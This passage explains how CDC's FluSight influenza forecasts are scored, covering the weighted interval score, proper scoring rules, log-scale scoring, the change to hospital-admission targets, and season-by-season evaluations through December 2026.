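Reporting a forecast as quantiles loses some information. Brooks, Ray and colleagues (2020) note in *Comparing ensemble approaches for short-term probabilistic COVID-19 forecasts in the U.S* that bins and quantiles are not equivalent. If a team's 0.50 and 0.55 quantiles are 100 and 110, it has put 5% of its probability between those values, but nobody else can tell how much of that 5% it assigned to 107. An analyst could estimate this by drawing a smooth curve through the quantiles, but would have no data to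 guide the curve beyond the outermost ones, where some outcomes fall. Bracher and colleagues point out that with 98% intervals for 50 states, even a perfectly calibrated model will miss about once a week. Those misses have a large effect on an average log score, so the analyst's guess about the tails could decide a team's rank.

The new format also changed how forecasters combine models. Averaging the probabilities of two models that disagree widens the forecast, but averaging their quantiles doesn't. For example, if two bell-shaped forecasts are centred on 2.0% and 2.8%, each with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, averaging their quantiles gives a forecast centred on 2.4% with the same standard deviation. The hub's official ensemble took the median of the models' values at each quantile level. Brooks and colleagues compared this median with a plain average and with a weighted average that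 used the weights with the best WIS over the previous four weeks. For state-level deaths in 2020, the median and the weighted average did about equally well, and both usually beat the plain average, which a few extreme forecasts could shift substantially.

FluSight adopted the quantile format when it changed what teams forecast. The pandemic had changed when people went to the doctor, and COVID-19 also causes flu-like illness, so ILINet percentages had become harder to interpret. From 2021–22, CDC instead asked teams to forecast weekly hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed flu, using the hub's 23 quantiles. Teams were still submitting quantiles in 2024–25, according to *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*. *EpiFlow* (2026) calls the WIS the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting.

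### The interval score

The WIS is built from a simpler score for a single interval. Suppose a team reports an interval from l to u and gives it a probability of 1 − α of containing the outcome y. For a 50% interval α is 0.5, and for a 95% interval it is 0.05. The interval score is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) × max(y − u, 0).

The first term is the interval's width. The second is a penalty for an outcome below the interval, and the third is for one above it, each proportional to the outcome's distance from the interval. Lower scores are better.

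The factor 2/α gives teams a reason to report honest intervals. For a 50% interval it equals 4. If the team raises the upper end by one admission, the extra width adds 1 penalty point whatever happens, but the change removes 4 points whenever the outcome lies above the interval. Raising the end therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as the team sees more than a one in four chance of an outcome above it. The expected penalty is lowest when that chance is exactly one in four, which is where the upper end of an honest 50% interval belongs. For a 95% interval the factor is 40, so the team does best by leaving 2.5% of its probability above the upper end.

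Cooke (2022), in *Comment on Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, objects to how this score trades confidence against width. He imagines an expert who thinks every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Her honest 90% interval, from 0.05 to 0.95, has an expected score of 0.95. An honest 2% interval, from 0.49 to 0.51, has a better expected score of 0.51, although it gives a reader no more information about the outcome. If she could choose her own level, she would therefore choose a very low one. FluSight teams can't do this, because CDC fixes the levels. Cooke accepts that fixed levels block the most extreme version of his example, in which the expert shrinks her interval to the single point 0.5. If she has to call that a 90% interval, her expected score is 5, more than five times as bad as the honest 0.95.

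### Combining the intervals

With K intervals and a median m, the weighted interval score is

WIS = [w₀ × |y − m| + w₁ × IS₁ + … + w_K × IS_K] / (K + ½).

Here |y − m| is the distance between the median and the outcome, and IS₁ to IS_K are the interval scores. The usual weights are w₀ = ½ for the median and w_k = α_k/2 for interval k, where α_k is that interval's α. FluSight uses 11 intervals, so K = 11.

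One interval is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a team's median is 100 admissions, its 50% interval runs from 80 to 120, and hospitals then admit 150 patients. The interval is 40 wide and missed by 30, so its score is 40 + 4 × 30 = 160. The distance from the median is 50. With weights of 0.5 and 0.25,

WIS = (0.5 × 50 + 0.25 × 160) / 1.5 = 43.3.

The result is in admissions, the same unit as the forecast. If the team had set all its quantiles to 100, expressing no uncertainty, its WIS would have been 50, the absolute error of the point forecast. Including some uncertainty lowered its score by 6.7.

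The score has three parts. The penalty for spread, which comes from the width of the interval, is 0.25 × 40 / 1.5 = 6.7. The penalty for underprediction is the other 36.7, which comes from the median's error and the distance from 120 to 150. The penalty for overprediction is zero.

Splitting the weighted interval score (WIS) into interval width and penalties for misses helps explain why one model beats another. Bracher and colleagues did this for one-week-ahead forecasts from two statistical models in the 2016–17 FluSight challenge, KCDE and SARIMA, after converting the bins to quantiles. The average WIS was 0.25 percentage points for KCDE and 0.35 for SARIMA. Their intervals were about equally wide, so the difference came from SARIMA's larger penalties for misses. Both models' intervals were too wide. SARIMA's 80% intervals contained 88% of the outcomes, and KCDE's contained all of them.

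The split also shows bias that the total score can hide. Suppose the team with the interval from 80 to 120 makes the same forecast for ten weeks. Its average WIS is 11.7 whether the outcome is 115 every week or 115 in five weeks and 85 in the other five. The team is always too low only in the first case, and its average penalty for underprediction is then twice as large as in the second. Cooke makes a related point about coin tosses, where a forecaster who always says 50% gets the same average score from a hundred heads as from fifty heads and fifty tails. Evaluators therefore usually also report coverage, which is how often the outcomes fell inside the intervals.

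A forecaster can't expect to gain by shrinking her intervals. Suppose she believes in the interval from 80 to 120 but reports 95 to 105:

| Admissions | WIS for 80 to 120 (her belief) | WIS for 95 to 105 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| 110 | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| 120 | 13.3 | 18.3 |
| 150 | 43.3 | 48.3 |

The narrow interval improves her score by at most 5 points, and worsens it by 5 points whenever the outcome lies outside 80 to 120, which she thinks happens half the time. At best she would expect to break even, and only if she saw no chance of an outcome from 80 to 95 or from 105 to 120.

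### Credit for near misses without a reason to hedge

The multibin score encouraged teams to hedge because it treated every week in its window as equally correct. A score that worsens with each week of error still gives a team credit for a near miss, but also gives it a reason to report the week it thinks most likely.

For forecasts of whole weeks, the ranked probability score does this. It looks at cumulative probabilities. Let F(x) be the reported probability that the peak comes in week x or earlier. Once the season is over, the right answer for each week is either 1, if the peak had come by then, or 0. The score adds up the squared differences:

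RPS = Σ (F(x) − A(x))²,

where A(x) is that right answer. Lower is better. A forecaster who is certain of week 4 scores 1 if the peak comes in week 5 and 4 if it comes in week 8. The ordinary log score, with CDC's floor, would be −10 in both cases.

The forecaster who thinks the peak is equally likely to come in week 3, 4 or 5 has cumulative probabilities of 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If she reports these, she scores 0.22 if the peak comes in week 4 and 0.56 if it comes in week 3 or 5, so her expected score is 0.44. If she claims to be certain of week 4, she scores 0 when she is right and 1 when she is wrong, so her expected score is 0.67. Lower scores are better, so she does better by reporting what she believes, whereas under the multibin score her best report was to claim certainty.

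The same holds for any belief. If she thinks the peak has a probability P of coming by a certain week but reports F, the expected squared difference for that week is P(1 − P) + (F − P)². She can't change the first part, and the second is zero only if F equals P. The ranked probability score is therefore strictly proper. Applied to the four beliefs that Bracher used against the multibin score, it reverses the incentive every time:

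| Belief about the peak week | Expected RPS of the honest report | Expected RPS of the best multibin report |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 3 to 5: one third each | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Weeks 2 to 6: 1/12, 1/4, 1/3, 1/4, 1/12 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Weeks 2 to 6: 1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Weeks 2 to 6: 60%, 20%, 12.5%, 5%, 2.5% | 0.49 | 0.87 |

For quantities on a continuous scale, an integral over all values x replaces the sum over weeks, and the result is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which the WIS approximates. Bracher and colleagues show this using a score for a single quantile. If a team reports q as its quantile at level τ, the penalty is 2τ for every unit by which the outcome exceeds q, or 2(1 − τ) for every unit by which it falls below q. The CRPS is the average of these penalties over all levels between 0 and 1, while the WIS is their average over the levels that teams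 report. In the example with 150 admissions, the penalties for the quantiles 80, 100 and 120 are 35, 50 and 45, which again average 43.3. FluSight's 23 levels are closer together at the extremes, so its WIS gives the tails slightly more weight than the CRPS does.

Bracher and colleagues rescored the short-term forecasts of 26 models from the 2016–17 challenge to see how much the choice of score matters. The WIS and the CRPS agreed almost perfectly. The WIS also agreed closely with the multibin score, so CDC could have obtained much the same ranking with a proper score. Agreement with the ordinary log score was weaker, partly because two models had good central estimates but tails that were much too thin. The same three models ranked highest under every score, though teams had prepared these forecasts for the multibin score and might have submitted different ones for the WIS.

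The WIS also limits the effect of data revisions, which was one of CDC's original reasons for the multibin window. If CDC revises an outcome by ten admissions, a team's WIS for that forecast changes by at most ten. A tiny correction therefore can't ruin a good score, as it could under binned scoring by moving the outcome across a bin edge.

### What the WIS does not score

The outermost quantiles leave 1% of the probability at each end, and the WIS ignores how a team would distribute it. Suppose two teams report the same 23 quantiles, with the highest at 500 admissions. One thinks 600 is the worst possible outcome, and the other sees a small chance of 5,000. They get the same score whatever happens. Neither has misreported anything, but a hospital planning for a rare disaster can't learn from these forecasts that one team thought 5,000 admissions were possible.

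The score also treats each week separately. A team may think that admissions will either rise for four weeks or fall for four weeks, but its quantiles for each week won't show that the weeks move together. Health officials therefore can't use the quantiles to work out the chance of a given peak, which teams had forecast directly under the old seasonal targets.

When an outcome falls far outside the intervals, the WIS penalty grows only in proportion to the distance. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of hospital beds, F with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and G with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The outcome is 190. F does slightly better on the log score, at −9.37 against −9.69, because its wider distribution gives 190 a little more probability. G does better on the WIS, where lower is better, because it was closer. It scores 88.9 against 105.3 for F,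 according to the corrected figures that Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022) published in *Correction*. G would also have left a hospital that planned for the 95% quantile better prepared, with 128 beds instead of 118, though both are far short of 190.

This tolerance weakens the penalty for overconfidence. Narrowing a forecast's standard deviation from an honest 0.4 points to 0.25, which cuts skill under the ordinary log score by more than a quarter, raises the expected CRPS only from 0.226 to 0.235 points, or about 4%. A forecaster still expects a worse score from misreporting, but a team whose model is overconfident by mistake gains less by fixing it. Bracher and colleagues concede that the log score may be the better choice where a single badly wrong forecast would have severe consequences.

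### Large states and busy weeks

The WIS is measured in admissions, so scores are usually largest where admissions are highest. If a team's forecasts are bell-shaped and well calibrated, with a standard deviation of 10% of the expected number, its expected CRPS is about 113 for a state with 2,000 expected admissions and 1.1 for a state with 20. The large state therefore counts a hundred times as much in the average. Similarly, a week at the height of the season counts far more than a quiet week in October. Mathis and colleagues left national forecasts out of most of their FluSight averages because those forecasts would have had too much influence.

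A team can therefore improve its average score most by working on large states and on the weeks around the peak. Cutting its uncertainty by a tenth lowers the score by about 11 admissions in the large state and 0.1 in the small one. Under the log score, the same proportional cut would have improved the score equally in both.

A careless forecast for the small state worsens the team's overall score only slightly, but the team still has no reason to misreport. Its forecast for that state affects only that state's score, which is best, on average, when the team reports what it believes.

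Bracher and colleagues think the weighting is right because forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. They also warn against dividing each error by the outcome to remove this weighting. Doing so would lead forecasters to report too few admissions. Suppose a forecaster sees a 40% chance of 100 admissions and a 60% chance of 400. Her median is 400, but reporting it gives an expected percentage error of 120%, because she would be 300% too high if the outcome were 100. Reporting 100 gives an expected error of only 45%.

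### Scoring forecasts on a logarithmic scale

In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) propose another remedy, which is to take the logarithm of both the forecast and the outcome before calculating the WIS. Their main argument is that epidemics tend to grow or shrink by a proportion each week, so a forecaster's main task is to estimate that proportion, and equal mistakes in that estimate lead to unequal errors in the number of cases.

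Suppose a state has 100 admissions a week, growing at a continuous rate of 0.3 a week. After two weeks there are 182. A forecaster who thought the rate was 0.2 predicted 149, and one who thought it was 0.4 predicted 223. They were equally wrong about growth, but the first is off by about 33 admissions and the second by about 40. On the logarithmic scale both have an error of 0.2, which is the error in the growth rate multiplied by the two weeks.

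Taking logarithms also makes errors roughly relative, so forecasting half the true number adds about the same penalty in a small state as in a large one. If uncertainty is a fixed percentage of the expected number, every target has about the same expected score, which would be about 0.06 for both states in the example. Since zero has no logarithm, Bosse and colleagues add 1 to every value first.

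The transformed score remains proper because it applies the same scoring rule to the logarithm of admissions, and taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the values. If a forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance of at most 120 admissions, she must also think there is a 75% chance that the logarithm of admissions is at most the logarithm of 120. An honest team therefore submits the same 23 numbers whichever scale the evaluators use.

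This works only if the evaluators choose the transformation without looking at the forecast or the outcome, and apply it before scoring. Taking the logarithm of the finished score makes it improper. Halving a score from 2 to 1 would then count as much as halving it from 200 to 100, so a forecaster would gain by aiming for a few extremely good scores. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, forecasters whose true uncertainty was 1 got the best logged scores by reporting 0.9.

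To see how the logarithmic scale changes real rankings, they used COVID-19 case and death forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, made between March 2021 and December 2022. They compared seven models that had forecast both quantities for 32 countries, one to four weeks ahead, on at least 46 dates. They excluded data that the hub had marked as anomalous, about 13% of the observations, and a very small number of extremely inaccurate forecasts.

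On the ordinary scale, scores rose almost in proportion to the numbers being forecast. Bosse and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores of two-week case forecasts, and on that curve a forecast of 100,000 cases would have a WIS about 3,200 times as high as a forecast of 10. On the logarithmic scale, the forecast of 10 would have the higher score, by a factor of only about two.

For any single forecast, the two scales mostly ranked the models in the same order. When scores were averaged over many countries and weeks, the rankings changed considerably, more so for forecasts further ahead. On the ordinary scale, the largest penalties came from predicting a continued rise when cases had already peaked. The logarithmic scale gave more weight to missing the start of a new wave, even though the numbers were still small. One model that often predicted too high did better on the logarithmic scale.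 The hub's baseline model did worse, because its intervals often reached down to zero, which makes them extremely wide in relative terms. The hub's ensemble came first on both scales.

Bosse and colleagues recommend using the logarithmic scale alongside the ordinary one. Evaluators who care most about the total burden on hospitals have good reason to prefer the ordinary scale, while those who want early warning of a new wave may prefer the logarithmic one. The number added before taking logarithms also affects what the score emphasizes. When Bosse and colleagues added 0.001 instead of 1, the smallest countries had the most influence on the average.

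Mathis and colleagues scored forecasts from FluSight's 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons on both scales, and the same five models led each season either way. The choice of scale could make a large difference for lower-ranked models. In 2022–23, after adjustment for which forecasts each model had submitted, one model from Johns Hopkins University had a WIS 88% worse than the baseline model's on the ordinary scale and 18% better on the logarithmic scale.

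## 2021 to December 2026: forecasting hospital admissions

When FluSight resumed in January 2022, after a season with too little flu to hold a challenge, CDC asked teams to forecast how many patients hospitals would admit each week with laboratory-confirmed flu. Weekly admissions have been the main target since then. CDC has gradually added four other targets: the trend in admissions, the peak week, the height of the peak, and the share of emergency department visits for flu.

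### From clinic visits to hospital admissions

Unlike the ILINet percentage, a count of confirmed admissions covers only flu. The count came from a federal system that tracked COVID-19 in hospitals. According to Mathis and colleagues, that system was the first to record confirmed flu admissions systematically in all 50 states.

Revisions were also smaller than they had often been in ILINet. In 2021–22, 94% of changes to published state counts were smaller than ten admissions, as were 83% in 2022–23. Ten admissions can still be a large share of a small state's total.

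However, the new system had almost no history. Teams had ILINet figures going back to the 1990s, but only one earlier season of national admissions data, in which hardly anyone had flu. Hospitals did not have to report flu admissions until 2 February 2022, so the count rose that month partly because more hospitals were reporting. CDC therefore left the first six weeks of forecasts out of its evaluation and started with those of 21 February. The reporting requirement lapsed from May to October 2024, which cut off the end of the 2023–24 data.

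### The five targets

CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026* guidelines list the targets in order of priority:

| Target | What a team submits | First season |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly hospital admissions | Quantiles for each of four weeks | 2021–22 |
| Share of emergency department visits due to flu | Quantiles for each of four weeks | 2025–26 |
| Trend in admissions | Probabilities for five categories | 2022–23 |
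| Peak week | A probability for each week | Probably 2024–25 |
| Peak incidence (the highest weekly count) | Quantiles | Probably 2024–25 |

The date for the two peak targets is inferred from the 2025–26 guidelines, which still define the peak week as the one with the most admissions "during the 2024-2025 season". That wording looks left over from the year before.

The 2025–26 challenge opened on Wednesday 19 November 2025, five weeks later than CDC first planned. On Wednesdays CDC publishes the admissions for the week that ended the previous Saturday, and forecasts are due at 11 p.m. the same day. In the first round, teams had figures up to 15 November and forecast the weeks ending 22 and 29 November and 6 and 13 December. Their newest figure was for a week that had ended four days earlier, whereas under ILINet it would have been nine days earlier.

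Teams can also submit a forecast for the week whose data CDC has just published, but CDC doesn't score it. *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations* reports that some teams copied the published number in 2023–24, and CDC left that week out of its ranking.

CDC scores the admissions forecasts with the WIS. Its guidelines don't name a score for the other four targets. The WIS would suit the two that use quantiles, and the ordinary log score or the ranked probability score would suit the trend and the peak week. A team doesn't need to know which of these CDC will choose, because all of them are proper.

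CDC added forecasts of emergency department visits so that it could base its public messages on them instead if hospital data became unavailable or the admissions forecasts got worse. The forecasts predict the percentage of all visits that have a discharge diagnosis of flu. Emergency departments report this data voluntarily, though many do so automatically, according to CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Emergency Department Visit Percentages*. Like the ILINet percentage, this percentage can rise over a holiday even when flu has not increased, because it depends on the total number of visits.

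Teams may also submit 100 simulated trajectories of admissions over the next four weeks. Unlike the quantiles, which describe each week separately, the trajectories show how the weeks are related. An official can, for example, count how many trajectories rise in all four weeks. CDC asks teams not to draw the values separately from each week's quantiles, because that would lose the relationship between weeks.

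### Forecasting the direction of change

The trend target began as an experiment in 2022–23. Mathis and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to underpredict admissions during steep rises and overpredict them during steep falls, especially if the models disagree about when the peak will come.

Suppose a state has 200 admissions a week. Half the models forecast 300 in two weeks' time, and the other half place the peak in the past and forecast 100. FluSight's ensemble takes the median of the models' values at each quantile level, so it predicts about 200, which no model forecasts. If the same models give probabilities for categories of change and CDC averages them, the result is roughly a 50% chance of a large increase and a 50% chance of a large decrease. Officials can then see that admissions are unlikely to stay near 200.

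The five categories are large increase, increase, stable, decrease and large decrease. To assign one, CDC takes the final admission rate per 100,000 people in the week being forecast and subtracts the rate in the latest week for which data were available when teams made their forecasts. (The formula in the guidelines subtracts the current week's rate instead, but that would make the change over the shortest period always zero, so the written definition must be right.) The thresholds are the same in every state but depend on how far ahead the forecast is.

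Any change of fewer than ten admissions counts as stable. Ten admissions are 1.7 per 100,000 people in a state of 600,000, but 0.03 per 100,000 in a state of 30 million. Admissions in a small state can therefore double from eight to sixteen and still count as stable.

CDC based the thresholds on past seasons. *A framework for classifying disease trends applied to influenza-associated hospital admissions* describes a similar exercise with data from FluSurv-NET, an older hospital surveillance network. Under the paper's thresholds, 2022–23 and 2023–24 had similar numbers of stable weeks, but 2022–23 had more large increases and decreases. A team that took its probabilities for large increases and decreases directly from one season would have been wrong about the other.

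The choice of score matters here because the categories have an order. Suppose two teams each give a 20% chance to a large increase, which then happens. The first team gives the remaining 80% to an increase, and the second gives it to a large decrease. Both get an ordinary log score of −1.61. Under the ranked probability score, where lower is better, the first team gets 0.64 and the second gets 2.56.

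Mathis and colleagues wanted someone to assess how useful the trend forecasts are. Davis, Kaur and colleagues addressed this question in a multi-season evaluation, which CDC lists among its August 2026 publications.

### Ties and peaks that have passed

If two weeks tie for the highest count in a state, CDC doesn't score that state's peak-week forecasts. Ties were more likely when teams forecast ILINet's rounded percentages, and CDC accepted either week as correct. CDC expects few ties in admissions because the counts can reach the thousands, though ties are more likely in states with only a few dozen admissions at the peak.

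CDC's only stated reason for leaving ties out is that they are rare. One advantage is that CDC doesn't have to credit a team with the total probability of two weeks, as the multibin score did. The rule slightly changes the best report. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to a peak in week 52 alone, 40% to week 1 alone, 15% to week 5 and 5% to a tie between weeks 52 and 1. Since a tie won't count, she does best to divide the other three probabilities by 0.95 and report 42%, 42% and 16%. Health officials lose almost no information, because she had to assign the 5% to individual weeks anyway.

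CDC also asks teams to keep forecasting the peak until the end of the season, even if they think it has passed. Teams can decline, because all the targets are optional. CDC doesn't explain the request, but there are good reasons for it. If one team stopped in January and another went on until May, the second team's average score would include months of easy forecasts. Admissions may also rise to another peak, and in 2024–25 they had several.

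The guidelines suggest that a team in this position could give a probability of 1 to the highest week so far. Under the log score, this is bad advice for anyone who isn't certain that the peak has passed. Suppose a forecaster sees a 2% chance that a later week will be higher, and CDC applies its old floor of −10. If she reports 100%, her expected score is −0.20. If she reports 98% and puts the remaining 2% on the right later week, it is −0.10.

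### The first two seasons

Twenty-six teams submitted forecasts in each of the first two seasons. Mathis and colleagues evaluated the models that supplied at least 75% of the state forecasts, comparing each with a baseline model that carries the latest weekly count forward and bases its uncertainty on the size of past weekly changes. A relative WIS below 1 means a model did better than this baseline.

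| | 2021–22 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Models better than the baseline | 6 of 23 | 12 of 18 |
| The same, without CDC's own baseline and ensemble | 5 of 21 | 11 of 16 |
| Best model's relative WIS | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Ensemble's relative WIS | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Ensemble's rank | 2nd | 5th |
| Outcomes inside the ensemble's 95% interval, one week ahead | 89% | 86% |
| The same, four weeks ahead | 83% | 78% |

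In 2021–22, only 5 of the 21 submitted models beat a baseline forecast that admissions over the next month would stay at last week's level. This was partly because the models had so little data to learn from. The baseline was also probably harder to beat that year, since admissions stayed fairly low and changed slowly. In 2022–23, 11 of 16 models beat it, but part of that rise may reflect a worse baseline. Admissions rose sharply in October and November, peaked in early December and fell by almost nine-tenths by the end of January, and a forecast of no change does badly in such a season.

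The ensemble's relative WIS improved from 0.82 to 0.77, although its intervals missed more often. In one week of November 2022, its 95% intervals for the week ahead contained the outcome in only 29% of the states and territories. For forecasts four weeks ahead, the lowest weekly share was 15%. Admissions tend to rise in many states at the same time, so when the ensemble underestimated the national wave, it was wrong almost everywhere.

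Almost all the individual models were overconfident as well. Short data histories and unusual seasons are enough to explain this. It doesn't suggest hedging, since the WIS gives teams no reason to narrow their forecasts.

The ensemble rarely did badly for a whole season in any one place, which was its main strength. It did at least as well as the baseline in 47 of 52 states and territories in 2021–22 and in all 52 the next year, more than any submitted model in either season. Only Carnegie Mellon's CMU-TimeSeries had a better overall score than the ensemble in both seasons.

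### The evaluation of 2023–24

Flu returned to a more usual pattern in 2023–24, with a national peak in the last week of December. In CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, the ensemble did better than 27 of 28 models, all except Flusion, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The baseline did better than only nine of the contributed models.

The ensemble still had trouble when the trend changed. Its 50% interval missed the rise in November and the decline in January, and coverage across the models was lowest in the week of the peak. Nine models, including the ensemble, had 95% intervals that contained more than 90% of the outcomes over the whole season.

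After the first two seasons, CDC changed its main measure to the WIS calculated on the logarithmic scale, so that large states would not dominate the result. Models still tended to beat the baseline by more in large states such as Texas and California than in Alaska or Puerto Rico. Small counts vary randomly from week to week in ways no model can predict, which probably explains much of the difference.

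CDC's account of how it averaged the scores is more troubling. CDC says it compared the geometric mean of a model's WIS with that of the baseline's. If it took these means over individual scores, it was in effect averaging their logarithms, and Bosse and colleagues had shown that taking the logarithm of a score after computing it makes the score improper.

Suppose a team would score 0.10 in each of two weeks with honest forecasts, and 0.02 and 0.30 with narrower ones. Narrowing the forecasts worsens the ordinary average from 0.10 to 0.16 but improves the geometric mean from 0.10 to 0.08. The incentive to narrow them is probably mild, as it was in the simulation by Bosse and colleagues.

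CDC may instead have meant the usual way of calculating relative WIS, which involves a geometric mean of ratios, each comparing two models' ordinary average scores on the forecasts both submitted. That better fits CDC's stated reason for using the geometric mean, which was to compare teams fairly when some had not forecast every state. The usual method doesn't take the logarithm of any single forecast's score, so it would not create the incentive in the example.

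### Later seasons and the ten-season review

The same ensemble can look excellent or mediocre depending on the measure. Part of the case for it comes from *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, in which researchers from CDC and the University of Massachusetts compared the ensemble with the baseline over three seasons on the ordinary scale. Their results for states and territories were:

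| Season | Ensemble's average WIS | Baseline's average WIS | Ensemble's advantage | Outcomes inside the ensemble's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 (to February) | 62 | 85 | 27% | 81% |
| 2023–24 | 43 | 57 | 26% | 92% |
| 2024–25 | 75 | 125 | 40% | 91% |

The ensemble's average score was worse in 2024–25 than in either earlier season, but its advantage over the baseline was the largest of the three seasons. Admissions changed quickly that winter, which worsened the baseline's score more than the ensemble's.

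The ensemble's rank among the other models is less clear. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026), which presents the Influpaint model, includes an unofficial ranking by total WIS. The ensemble came 8th of 32 in 2023–24, although CDC's evaluation of that season had put it behind only one model. It came 20th of 42 in 2024–25. For 2024–25, the Carnegie Mellon group reported 140.8 for the ensemble and 128.6 for the best model, PSI-PROF, in Delphi's *season summary 2025*.

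The unofficial ranking used the ordinary scale, which favours models that do well in large states and busy weeks, while CDC used the logarithmic scale. The two rankings also included different sets of models. Even so, a drop from second to eighth in the same season is large enough that a team's claim to have beaten the ensemble means little unless the team names the measure.

Rankings also depend on whether teams forecast in real time. When Influpaint's makers ran its latest version on the 2023–24 season after the season ended, it ranked 5th of 32. The version they entered that winter ranked 24th of 27 by average WIS and 20th by relative WIS, and its 50% intervals contained only 29% of the outcomes. The makers had improved the method by the time of the later run, but they also knew how the season had gone.

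The longest comparison, a June 2026 review by Hines and colleagues, covers the six ILINet seasons from 2014–15 to 2019–20 and the four admissions seasons from 2021–22 to 2024–25. They used forecast skill for the ILINet seasons and relative WIS on the logarithmic scale for the admissions seasons. CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts every year.

No type of model was consistently best. Statistical models, which extrapolate from patterns in past data, generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning models in the ILINet seasons, but not consistently in the admissions seasons. One possible reason is that statistical models benefited from ILINet's long history and lost that advantage when the target changed.

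Hines and colleagues also found that teams with more years in the challenge tended to forecast more accurately, with a statistically significant association in four seasons. As with the similar finding from 2015–16, teams may have learned from taking part, or weaker teams may have left. A correlation within each season can't distinguish between these explanations, but following the same teams from year to year would help.

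In 2025–26, admissions peaked in the week ending 27 December, according to CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 11, 2026* warns that forecasts had again become less accurate when admissions changed quickly.

### Models fitted to the weighted interval score

A team that tuned its model to CDC's multibin score could end up with forecasts that were too narrow. The WIS is proper, so tuning to it should push a model towards the quantiles that its past errors justify. Some of the most successful FluSight models do this directly, using quantile regression.

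Quantile regression chooses each quantile to minimize the same penalties that make up the WIS. For the 0.75 quantile, the penalty is 1.5 points for each admission by which the outcome exceeds the forecast, and half a point for each admission by which it falls short. Suppose that in five similar past weeks admissions changed by −10, 0, 10, 20 and 60. These are the total penalties for different choices:

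| Forecast change | Penalty for outcomes above it | Penalty for outcomes below it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 15 | 105 |
| 20 | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| 30 | 45 | 50 | 95 |
| 60 | 0 | 110 | 110 |

The model therefore uses 20, because four of the five past changes were 20 or less. In practice, the number can vary by week because the model fits a formula that predicts each quantile from recent admissions, with coefficients that minimize the total penalty.

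CMU-TimeSeries was a basic model of this kind in the first two seasons. It came first in 2021–22 and second in 2022–23, and its 50% intervals contained 47% and 49% of the outcomes. Its 95% intervals contained only 90% and 87%, so it was still overconfident about extremes despite being fitted to the right score. A model can learn the 0.975 quantile only from rare events, and these teams had few past seasons to learn from.

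Flusion, which Ray and colleagues described in the journal *Epidemics* in 2025, also uses quantile regression. It adds a Bayesian time-series model and trains on several sources of flu data together. Its first place in 2023–24 therefore doesn't separate the benefit of fitting to the score from the benefit of the additional data.

Fitting to the WIS on the ordinary scale is also slightly different from fitting to CDC's main measure, which uses a logarithmic scale and so gives small states much more weight. A simple model that uses one formula for all states has to compromise between them, and if a team fits it on the ordinary scale, it will mostly suit the large ones.

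CDC could apply the same idea to its ensemble by giving more weight to models with better recent scores. The three-season study of ensembles tested this, with the weights

wₘ = exp(−θrₘ) / Σ exp(−θrₖ).

Here rₘ is model m's relative WIS over the previous two, four or six weeks, and the sum runs over all the models. If θ is zero, every model gets the same weight. If θ is 5, a model with a relative WIS of 0.8 gets 7.4 times the weight of one with 1.2. Each week the researchers chose the θ that would have given the ensemble the best WIS over the training weeks, and they capped each model's weight at 30%.

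They tried six versions, using either a weighted mean or a weighted median with each of the three training periods. At least one version beat the unweighted ensemble in every season, nationally and for the states. For the states, the best version's WIS was lower than the unweighted ensemble's by 13% in 2022–23, 6% in 2023–24 and 4% in 2024–25. These figures overstate the method's benefit, because nobody could have known in advance which of the six would do best. The weighted median with six weeks of training did better than the unweighted ensemble in the first two seasons and slightly worse in the third.

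Some versions did much worse than the unweighted ensemble. In 2022–23, the mean with six weeks of training had a national WIS 3.6 times as high. Models that forecast well during six weeks of rising flu may forecast poorly once it starts to fall. The researchers concluded that the unweighted median may be the better choice until one of the alternatives proves consistent.

### The challenge in December 2026

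On 2 December 2026, 43 groups contributed 53 forecasts to the ensemble, according to CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026). In early March 2025, 29 groups had contributed 34 forecasts, and a year later 32 groups contributed 41. Flusion and CMU-TimeSeries are still taking part. Other entrants include California's health department, CDC's Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics, and Google Science AI, which submits FluEns.

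On 2 December, the ensemble predicted that admissions would probably rise, to between 14,200 and 53,300 in the week ending 19 December. The top of that range is almost four times the bottom.

Teams also had unusually incomplete data. For the latest week, which included Thanksgiving, fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported nationally and in each of 33 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico. CDC warned that this could make the forecasts less reliable. CDC scores forecasts against later, more complete figures, so teams had to estimate how many admissions were missing from the latest week before they could forecast the next one.

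## Why competing for rank or choosing what to submit can still distort reports

The weighted interval score is proper, so a team that wants the best expected score should report what it believes. But a team may care more about its rank than its score, and FluSight also lets teams choose which forecasts to submit. A proper score doesn't remove the incentives that come from competing for rank or choosing what to submit.

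### Playing to win

Suppose two forecasters both believe there is a 60% chance that flu admissions will rise next week, and the one with the better score wins a prize. If both report 60%, they tie, and a coin toss gives each a 50% chance of winning. If one reports 61% instead, she scores better whenever admissions rise, so she believes she has a 60% chance of winning. The change lowers her expected log score by only 0.0002.

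Her rival can respond with 62%, and she can answer with 63%. They stop only when both report 100%. Neither can then gain by reporting less, because a lower report wins only if admissions don't rise, and both think the chance of that is 40%. Health officials would receive two forecasts of 100% for a rise that both forecasters think is 60% likely.

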